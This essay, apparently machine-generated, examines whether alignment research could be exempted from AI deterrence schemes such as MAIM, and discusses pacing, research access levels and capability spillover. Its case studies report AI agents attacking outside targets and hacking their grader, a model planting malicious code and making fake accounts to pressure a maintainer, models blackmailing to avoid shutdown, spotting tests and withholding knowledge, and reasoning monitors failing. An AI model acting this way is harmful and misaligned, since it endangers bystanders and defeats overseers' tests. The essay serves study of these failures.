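# Alignment and safety research as a protected category under AI deterrence

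## AI deterrence and the idea of a safety exemption

AI deterrence is the practice of discouraging a rival's dangerous AI project by threatening to disable it or impose other penalties. Strategists mostly discuss cases in which the United States or China comes close to building AI that would let it dominate the other or that no one could control. A safety exemption would be a written or tacit understanding between rivals that research into making AI safer will not trigger a deterrent response.

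Exempting safety research from deterrence is appealing because a threat that stops all advanced AI work also stops the work that might make advanced AI less dangerous. A delay achieves little if nobody learns how to control these systems in the meantime. However, safety researchers work with much the same models, chips and colleagues as the people who make the models more powerful, so a rival may have little more than the developer's word for which work is safety research.

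### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known scheme of AI deterrence is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, proposed it in the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Later that year, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restated the argument in reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They define superintelligence as AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that no great power would let a rival build it alone, and that capable states would threaten to sabotage any project that looked like an imminent threat to their survival.

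The name MAIM plays on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. But a nuclear power deters by promising to retaliate, whereas under MAIM a state acts first, against an unfinished project. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. This difference is important for any exemption because a state that retaliates is responding to an event it can usually recognise, while one that pre-empts has to judge what a laboratory is doing and where the work will lead, and will attack people who threatened nobody if it judges wrongly.

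Rivals have reason to feel threatened whether the project succeeds or fails. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that if it succeeds, a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. Assurances would not help much. In their example, Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use the technology peacefully. If the developers instead lose control of what they have built, every country is in danger, including the developer's allies. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney writes that for China, a misaligned superintelligence that disempowers everybody is no better than American dominance.

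Good alignment work, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, lowers the chance that a system will escape human control. It does nothing to reassure a rival who fears domination, and it may make that fear worse, because a government can use a system for military purposes with more confidence once it trusts the system to follow orders. Conversely, Delaney notes that if China could plant hidden flaws in American models, or merely claim to have done so, the United States might not dare to use them for sensitive purposes and would find a decisive advantage harder to reach.

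The threats form an escalation ladder that starts with espionage, rises through covert interference and cyberattacks to open attacks on data centres and their power supply, and ends in general conflict between states. A state that uses the milder steps signals discomfort while there is still time to negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to make the most serious threats against the riskiest ways of developing AI, so that a determined developer has a reason to choose a safer one. They also want inspections and other verification to eventually replace spying and sabotage.

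Whether any of this would happen is disputed. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reduces the argument to three premises and gives each a rough probability, conditional on the earlier ones. The premises are that China comes to expect near-total disempowerment if the United States builds superintelligence alone (about 70 percent), that China then acts and delays American AI by at least six months (60 percent), and that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent). The chance that all three hold is therefore roughly one in four. These numbers are one analyst's guesses, but they show how many things have to go right for the scheme to work.

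In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford complains that it is unclear whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation. Delaney finds both in the original paper. If MAIM is a forecast, a safety exemption is a guess about what frightened governments will choose to spare, but if it is a recommendation, its designers can write the exemption in.

### The red line and the acceptable uses

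A red line is an activity that a state says or implies would trigger a response. The red line that MAIM's proponents specify most clearly is intelligence recursion, which the original paper defines as "fully autonomous AI research and development" and distinguishes from today's practice, in which AI only assists human researchers. In a recursion, AI systems design their successors, which then design their own, with very little human supervision.

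There are good reasons for deterrence to focus on a recursion, in which AI research runs at machine speed. It could bring about both of the outcomes a rival fears. American and Chinese AI may be only months apart, but Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state running a recursion could pull away from a close competitor, and that the loss of human oversight at that speed makes an uncontrolled outcome more likely. A recursion also requires people, a site and a great many chips, so a spy or an inspector could in principle find it. There is nothing comparable to find with a threshold such as "artificial general intelligence", which Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss as vacuous. They also cite projections in which a recursion takes months or years, not days, to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to react.

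This is the clearest red line on offer, but it is still not clear. Delaney calls it fuzzy and continuous, and *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats MAIM's red lines in general as unclear and impossible to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can tolerate some ambiguity. Developments in 2026 have made the line harder to see. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic chief executive Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track the share of AI research that AI itself performs. That share can rise gradually from a little to almost everything without passing an obvious step.

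Even a well-placed outsider has trouble reporting on AI R&D inside a company. The nonprofit evaluator METR had a high level of access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so that competing developers would not see it, and METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A hostile government would ordinarily have less information than METR did.

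*Superintelligence Strategy* treats only some AI work as a target. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang ask states to separate destabilizing projects, which a rival sees as threats to its survival, from acceptable use, such as a data centre that runs consumer services. That example is easy to classify because a company answering customers' questions with a finished model is not building a new one. Research on how to control the next model is harder to classify. It is not a consumer service and need not be a bid for dominance, but it may go on in the same building as work that is. Alignment research that AI systems largely carry out themselves also comes very close to the red line. Hendrycks and Khoja do not address this case in their reply to critics. They discuss steering rivals towards less risky methods, but they name no kind of research that a rival should leave alone.

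### Whether any state has adopted the policy

No state has publicly adopted AI deterrence as its policy, though the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, is urging policymakers to implement it. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that most people do not yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to change once security officials understand the stakes. Delaney judges that missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects fall far outside accepted international conduct, but that cyberattacks are already normal.

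The visible parts of American defence policy point towards competition. *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) quotes a memorandum that the Secretary of Defense signed in January 2026. The memorandum's passage on system architecture refers to an "AI arms race" and the need to "maintain overmatch". A line about procurement is weak evidence, but a state that intends to stay ahead seems more like the state MAIM would deter than like one that has accepted mutual vulnerability.

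Public documents cannot settle the matter, and this memorandum has a classified annex. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that spying on rival AI projects, and preparing to disrupt them, already falls within the ordinary mandate of intelligence agencies and cyber commands. States could therefore drift into deterrence without announcing it. Any exemption would then also have to be tacit, and researchers relying on it might not know whether they had it.

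### Safety, alignment and capabilities research

Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, and it includes very different activities. Some researchers test models to find out what they can do and how they behave. Dawn Song, a vice president for AI research at Meta, describes two such tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of AI companies. The tests showed that AI agents can now find and exploit weaknesses in real software. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Oversight research develops ways to monitor AI agents and stop them.

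Alignment research is the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. For example, researchers might train a model to admit that it could not finish a task, even when a false report of success would have earned a better score. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same at lower cost. For example, a new training method might make a model better at writing computer code while using the same number of chips.

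These definitions sort research by its purpose, which an outsider cannot observe. The activities also overlap. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how developers at Anthropic and elsewhere train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it learns from rewards for what it produces, which teaches it to solve science problems and write code, and also to be honest and harmless. A safety exemption could therefore have to separate protected from unprotected work within a single training run.

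### Pacing

The same boundary has also become important in the debate over pacing, which does not involve sabotage. Pacing means deliberately controlling how fast capabilities advance in frontier models, the most capable models of their time. In June 2026, Scientific American reported, Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that social institutions and alignment research could keep up. The employees' statement followed in July with 1,171 signatures, including those of the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI.

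*Pacing the Frontier* warns that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Its signatories ask the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development deliberately, but they do not call for a slowdown. They want this work because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for doing so together do not yet exist.

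In September the heads of the companies went further. Amodei wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly. He cited the acceleration already mentioned and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI platform Hugging Face, and tried to hack into the system that was grading them. Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within twenty-four hours. Martin likens the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma in which none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others will not take advantage.

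Pacing in Amodei's sense does not halt training or technical progress. Companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, which Anthropic has committed itself to do;
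- companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress;
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, so far as anyone can verify compliance.

The plan depends on what developers do with the time they gain. Amodei thinks that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones, but that an extra year or two now, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. A pacing agreement therefore has to slow capabilities research while alignment research continues, perhaps faster than before. A safety exemption under AI deterrence poses the same problem. A company that mislabels its work under a pacing agreement breaks a promise to its competitors, whereas under AI deterrence the same mislabelling could provoke an attack, or prevent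 one that the rival would have thought justified.

The idea is also difficult to extend to rival states. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead in AI. That appeals to an American official, but a Chinese official might take it to mean that the leading country intends to stay ahead while it makes its systems more dependable. Under MAIM's assumptions, a rival will not tolerate that prospect.

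### What it would mean to protect safety research

People who want to protect safety research may mean different things by protection. The narrowest meaning, and the one most directly tied to AI deterrence, is immunity from attack. A rival commits, or simply decides, not to sabotage the research, and the developer need not do more of it than before.

In a pacing agreement, protection would more naturally mean that safety research does not count against a limit. How much this matters depends on what the limit measures. Kaplan discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Later training does not affect this figure, so a limit on loss alone would not count alignment work done at that stage, and nobody would have to label the work as safety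 research. It also would not count the coding and scientific skills that the model gains at the same stage. A limit on compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run models, would count all of this work unless the agreement made an exception, and the exception would be only as reliable as the records of who used which chips for what. Anthropic proposes making public how a company allocates its compute, among other figures.

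Protection can also mean a duty to do or fund the research. Pachocki's proposal comes close to this, because companies would not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone, which requires doing the research. Delaney recommends more alignment research whether one prefers MAIM or an American race to superintelligence, arguing that it would shorten any pause the world might need.

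Different kinds of safety exemption would have different effects. Suppose two governments cap the compute of every frontier company, and one company wants to use a tenth of its allowance for interpretability. If the rival government has promised only not to attack such work, the researchers must still compete with product teams for chips. Excluding interpretability from the cap gives them their own chips, but it raises the company's total compute and gives its managers a reason to label other projects interpretability. Requiring every company to use a tenth of its allowance for interpretability removes the competition for chips without raising the total, but it does not protect against a third state that never signed the agreement and can see only that a large data centre is running.

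## Why safety research needs frontier models, and how far

The case for a safety exemption rests on the extra time that deterrence could give safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out this reasoning in some detail in *Against racing to AGI*. They think it would be a mistake for countries, even the likely winner, to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent people in every cognitive domain. They consider deterrence along the lines of MAIM as one alternative.

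Deterrence would slow both sides, leaving more time for alignment research and for laws and institutions to adapt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not expect it to last, because chips and algorithms would keep improving until a developer could surpass today's frontier models without a large data centre that a rival could find and disable.

### What a delay is worth

According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, one reason time matters to safety researchers is that it lets them learn from each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it. If a race makes AI advance twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation and will know less when the next, more dangerous one arrives.

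The other reason comes from a simple model borrowed from Joe Carlsmith. Development is safe as long as a developer's most capable system stays within the range that the developer knows how to make safe. Safety research extends this range, while capabilities research pushes systems towards its edge. Much safety research measures how close systems are to that edge, but the measurements are of little use to a developer that would lose too much ground to a rival by stopping. Deterrence is a crude way to reduce that loss, since the rival has to stop too.

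Both reasons assume that safety research continues during the delay. If all safety work were equally useful, a two-year delay that halted 90% of it would yield about 2.4 months' worth of work, less than a three-month delay that halted none.

People who favour racing object that progress in alignment may depend mostly on progress in frontier AI, because researchers need strong systems to study and, increasingly, to do some of the research. Slowing AI would then slow alignment research too, and the delay would gain very little. Amodei's view that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 rests on the same premise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that treaties, legislation and institutions also need time and benefit much less from better models. This is a good defence of delay in general, but it does not help alignment researchers. If they do need increasingly strong models, their work could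 continue only under an exemption wide enough to let them train new frontier models.

Deterrence could also make alignment harder. Governments under threat will want AI systems that can prevail over a rival, and training a system for that purpose may teach it to seek power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that the net effect of deterrence on the risk from misaligned AI is unclear.

### Six levels of access

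Safety researchers work with anything from pen and paper to a newly trained frontier model. Each step up costs more and is harder to tell apart from the work a rival wants to deter.

| Access | What researchers can learn | What they cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, with no model | What would have to be true for a system to be safe | Whether any real model meets those conditions |
| Small models | Whether a training method works at all, in cheap experiments that others can repeat | Whether a much stronger model would respond in the same way |
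| Older frontier models | Causes of, and remedies for, failures that those models already show | Which failures will first appear in newer models |
| Running a current frontier model | How the model behaves now and, with access to its internals, some of what it computes without writing it down | Which part of its training caused the behaviour |
| Further training of a current frontier model | Whether a remedy works on that model | What difference another choice in pretraining would have made |
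| Training a new frontier model | Whether remedies still work on a stronger model, and whether it fails in new ways | How the model after it will behave |

The levels are less distinct in practice. Running a model can mean sending it questions, as a customer does, or recording its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes on the way to an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that turns activations into readable text. The researchers used it on Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released that model, and found cases in which the model treated its situation as a test without writing so. A tester who read only the model's output would have missed this. But the tool consists of two copies of the model under study, which the researchers train further. An exemption that let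 researchers run frontier models but not train them would therefore rule out one of the better ways of inspecting them.

### The Mythos 5 incident

A test that went wrong provides some of the best evidence that safety researchers need current models. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network in a cybersecurity exercise. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

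In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test, and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. When AISI first reported the incident in August, it described the behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new".

The institute then investigated why this had happened. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident from just before the model submitted the code. On long tasks, the software around a model periodically condenses the record of earlier work into a summary. The researchers edited this summary before letting the model continue, adding as many as 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that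 the model was on the real internet. A separate program with no internet connection simulated the responses to the model's actions.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, which would have reassured a tester who had only interviewed it. But when the researchers let it continue its task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits in place. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 samples.

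The researchers also built 100 new simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. The less capable Opus 4.8 did so in 8 percent, and the later Claude models did so in 1 percent (Opus 5), 0.3 percent (Mythos 5.1) and none (Opus 5.5). Among OpenAI's models the rate rose, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. An estimate of Mythos 5's behaviour based on the models on either side of it would have been far too low.

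The later Claude models' better results are harder to explain. Mythos 5 suggested in only 2 percent of runs that it might be in an alignment test, while the later Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic had improved the models' alignment or the models had become better at recognising a test. The results also depended heavily on the setting. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never attacked in the new scenarios but often did in the replay of the original incident, and only Opus 5.5 held back in both.

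Tests also go out of date. In April, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly 2026) described a test set-up and found that none of the models tried could reliably tell its records from real use. In the October study, which used other scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so AISI left it out of the replay. Testers who lost access to current models would not know when their tests had stopped working.

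AISI had much better access than an ordinary customer. It could read the models' full written reasoning and switch off the filters that block hacking, but it still could not establish the cause. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training had favoured completing the task, so the model tended towards conclusions that let it continue. For example, the model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers use such assistants. Confirming this suspicion would require details of the training process that AISI did not have, and experiments that varied that process.

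### Remedies from older and smaller models

Experiments of that kind often do not need a current model. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated an earlier failure in which Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. They worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4, from the family that was Anthropic's frontier in 2025, and the smaller Haiku 4.5. Using older models helped because Anthropic had pretrained both before it published the blackmail scenario, so neither could have learned about the test from its training data.

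Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of runs, averaged over scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1 percent.

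A quite different set of examples, about one twenty-eighth the size, did equally well. In these, a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. The model trained on them also did better on a broader check for misaligned behaviour. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent.

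The experiments also pointed to a cause in Claude 4's safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and did not prepare the model for situations where it could use tools and act by itself. Kutasov and colleagues reached this conclusion by training and comparing many versions of a model, which AISI could not do with Mythos 5.

Interpretability researchers also learn a good deal from older models. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-choice questions, all correctly. When each question came with a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy dropped to 48.1 percent. The researchers found a single internal feature, associated with refusal, that accounted for much of the drop, and suppressing it raised accuracy to 93 percent. This is a small case of a model withholding what it knows, and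 the researchers could trace it without using a frontier model.

Even very small models can be useful for safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten failures, including deception and flattery, in models with two to seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each attempt got about half an hour on one chip. For all ten failures, the selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size.

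However, Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers had already studied widely and could score with public benchmarks. Somebody has to notice a failure before anyone can write a benchmark for it. Mythos 5's conduct in July surprised the institute testing the model, so a team working only with small models would probably not have been looking for that conduct.

### Whether findings carry over to stronger models

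Anthropic has applied the methods from Kutasov and colleagues' *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards and has seen improvements. Opus 4.5 did not misbehave at all in the scenarios where Claude 4 had. This is good reason to think that a remedy found on one model can help a stronger one. However, Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale, and they do not believe the methods would stop a model from learning to game its rewards if its training encouraged that.

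Mythos 5 came later and presumably had much the same alignment training. If AISI is right that training had favoured task completion, its failure seems to fall into the gap that Kutasov and colleagues described. The remedy developed using older models worked well for an earlier problem but apparently did not prevent this one.

Alignment training may not carry over from one situation to another, even within a single model. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written for Anthropic's interpretability team, says that such training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This makes moving to a stronger model riskier, because developers give stronger models longer and less familiar tasks. A model that behaves well only in situations like those in its training will then meet more situations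 where it does not. The gap between Mythos 5's answers and its actions may be an example of this poor generalization.

Monitoring methods may not carry over to newer models either. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI relied heavily on written reasoning in its investigation. A team that had tested a monitoring method only on older models could easily overrate it.

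The difficulty goes beyond the step from weak models to strong ones. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment in which training on traits such as truthfulness had broadly improved a model's behaviour. They succeeded with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with about 20 billion parameters, but got much weaker results with two others. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for the other models and that newer models had less room to improve.

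Good behaviour in one generation of models is not a strong reason to expect it in the next. Eight months before the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most models at the time seemed pretty well aligned but that he was still very worried about future ones.

These results suggest that older and small models are useful for developing remedies but poorly suited to certifying that they work. Anthropic works roughly this way. According to Kutasov and colleagues, its researchers find a likely cause, test remedies in smaller experiments, and then apply the best ones to a large training run while watching for unexpected effects.

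### What a ban on new frontier models would leave

If deterrence stopped anyone from training another frontier model but the existing ones kept running, researchers would lose one of six levels of access. AISI could keep replaying the July incident, and Anthropic could vary the training of a copy of Mythos 5 to find out what went wrong.

Researchers could also keep comparing models from different developers and countries. In summer 2026 Anthropic ran simulations on frontier models from six developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Other work needs only existing records. After finding four incidents in another partner's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

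Safety researchers do not yet understand the models they have, so studying those models will occupy them for a long time. The racers' objection is therefore too strong. Alignment research would slow down without new frontier models but not stop, and some of it might go better if the models stayed the same long enough to study properly.

Researchers would lose the chance to see how a stronger model fails, test their remedies on it, and try different pretraining choices at full scale. This would do limited harm while the ban held, because there would be no stronger model to escape control. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to give way eventually, and the first developer to move past the old frontier would then be relying on remedies that nobody had tested on models that strong.

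The evidence therefore supports an exemption for running, inspecting and further training existing frontier models. It gives much less support to a standing right to train new ones for safety research. Excluding further training would be a serious mistake, because researchers could find failures in current models but would have to guess at fixes based on work with older ones. Much of this training is small. The advice examples in *Teaching Claude Why* came to about three million tokens (words or parts of words), so a limit on size could allow many such experiments while excluding anything like a new frontier model. The limit would also exclude the large training run that is the last step in Anthropic's process. Even modest further training can add capabilities, so a size limit would not remove that risk.

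The effect on safety research also depends on how a rival enforces the ban. An agreement can forbid new training but let researchers keep running existing models. A missile or cyberattack that disables a data centre would stop that work too, and the researchers there would be left with theory and whatever models fit on their remaining machines.

The case for allowing a new model would also get stronger as the delay went on. Once researchers had tried their remedies on every existing model, the biggest remaining uncertainty would be whether those remedies worked on a stronger one. They might then learn more from training one model slightly beyond the old frontier, with outside testers present from the start, than from another year with the old models. But the rival would see that someone else controlled the most capable AI system in the world.

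## Safety techniques that raised capabilities

An exemption for running, inspecting and further training existing frontier models would still give a rival reason to worry, because further training done for safety has made AI considerably more useful before. A gain in capability that results from safety work is called capability spillover.

Safety work can raise capabilities in several ways. It can make a model usable by getting it to apply its existing abilities to what people ask for. It can supply a training signal, a way to score the model's work on tasks where a computer can't check the answer. It can reveal how models work, which helps engineers design better ones. It can also let a developer deploy a model that would otherwise have embarrassed the company or harmed its customers, and the revenue then pays for the next model.

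### Human feedback

In the mid-2010s, reinforcement learning worked well for games, where the score tells the system how it is doing, but most tasks have no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind (2017), gave the example of a robot that has to clean a table. An engineer could write a formula that roughly captures a clean table, but the robot might maximise the formula without doing what anyone wanted. The paper linked this difficulty to the concern that AI systems would pursue objectives their developers did not intend.

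Their solution was to learn the score from people. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The system trains to earn a high predicted reward, its new behaviour supplies new clips, and the cycle repeats. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards that the model predicts for clips A and B, then the probability that a person prefers A is

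P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a predicted 50 percent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises that chance to about 73 percent. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in a similar way. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the choices people made.

The method was practical because people had to give feedback on less than 1 percent of the system's interactions with its environment. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of their time, although it was unclear how anyone could have written a formula for a backflip.

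Five years later, OpenAI's alignment team applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that had learned only to predict text. GPT-3 often treated a request as a passage to continue. When someone asked it in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it produced more requests for stories. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT in three steps:

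1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. This step used 33,000 prompts.
3. The model answered 31,000 prompts and learned, by reinforcement learning, to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

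The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They chose InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters. On tasks where the answer should draw only on text the user supplied, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21 percent versus 41 percent).

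Limiting the size of training runs would not have prevented the spillover from InstructGPT if the limit still allowed small amounts of further training. The main reinforcement learning run for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second). GPT-3's original training took 3,640. The new training used less than 2 percent as much compute, yet Ouyang and colleagues judged that it did more for helpfulness than making the model a hundred times larger. They concluded that spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models, at least for their customers' tasks.

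Human feedback seems to have mostly made existing abilities easier to use. Contractors' preference for a small model's answers does not show that it knew more than a large one. The training lowered scores on several public tests of reading and translation, an effect researchers call an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing some ordinary text prediction back into the training, but InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on some of the tests. Making a model easier to use is a large gain for a company with customers, but it may matter less to a government worried about new weapons than a model that can solve harder problems.

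Such a government might worry more about obedience, because a model that follows instructions better is more useful to whoever gives them, including an army. When the researchers asked InstructGPT and GPT-3 for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic.

By 2026, learning from preferences had become one part of the much larger reinforcement learning stage that Kaplan describes. Much of the reward in that stage comes from automatic checks rather than human judgement, so the 2017 paper accounts for only part of what reinforcement learning has since done for language models.

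### AI feedback

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, and people cannot reliably judge work they do not understand. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic researchers had an AI do much of the judging. The model drafted an answer to a harmful request, criticised the draft using a written principle, and rewrote it. The researchers first trained the model on the rewritten answers. The model then compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices replaced human choices about harmfulness in training the reward model.

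The safety motive was to supervise AI systems as they become more capable. But the method also removes a bottleneck in training models on tasks without checkable answers, because an AI can make a million comparisons without the developer paying contractors for each one. The written principles the AI follows do not have to be about harm, so a developer could just as easily ask it which of two business plans is more persuasive.

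Anthropic still trains Claude on a constitution, and the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues described earlier, which used documents about that constitution, belong to the same line of work. The Chinese company DeepSeek also adopted the approach, using DeepSeek-V3's own votes as feedback on open-ended tasks, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It is hard to tell how much AI feedback adds by itself, because developers combine it with many other methods.

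### Grading each step of the reasoning

Training that rewards only final answers also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, and in the worst case the model learns to exploit the grader. One remedy is to grade every step of the reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) tested this at OpenAI on competition mathematics.

People marked about 800,000 individual steps in solutions written by a model based on GPT-4. A reward model learned to predict whether each step was correct, and it scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities for its steps. For comparison, a second reward model learned only from final answers. Both models had to pick the best of many attempted solutions to a problem.

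The system solved 78.2 percent of a representative set of 500 problems when the step grader chose its answers. On 234 questions from exams too recent to have been in the training data, the step grader reached 72.9 percent, compared with 63.8 percent for the answer grader and 61.3 percent for taking the most common answer. Lightman and colleagues called this a "negative alignment tax" because the method they considered safer also performed better, and they hoped this would encourage developers to adopt it. A rival would see the same result as spillover from safety research into capabilities.

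*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) lists step grading among the ways to improve a finished model and reports a gain of about 8 percent over answer grading. Researchers then removed the need for human graders. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a system called Math-Shepherd, in which a model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the step's grade is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. Later work extended step grading to AI agents.

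But step grading did not drive the next big advance in reasoning. DeepSeek tried it early while developing its R1 model and gave it up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises why. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and a model trained against a learned grader ends up gaming it. For reasoning tasks, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) instead describes using fixed rules to reward answers that are correct and in the right format. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), this approach became prominent after R1's success.

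So the field moved back towards grading outcomes, which Lightman and colleagues had considered less safe. By 2026 step graders were mostly a supplement, used when a final answer gives too little information, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) still describes them as open to gaming. The original experiment raised capability, though its lasting effect was probably small. This history also suggests that developers who use a safety method for its performance will drop it once something else performs better.

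### Interpretability and new architectures

Interpretability researchers study finished models, but in at least one fairly clear case their work helped improve later ones. In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic researchers described induction heads, small mechanisms inside language models that continue a repeated pattern. If a first name and surname have appeared together earlier in a text, an induction head helps the model supply the surname when the first name comes up again.

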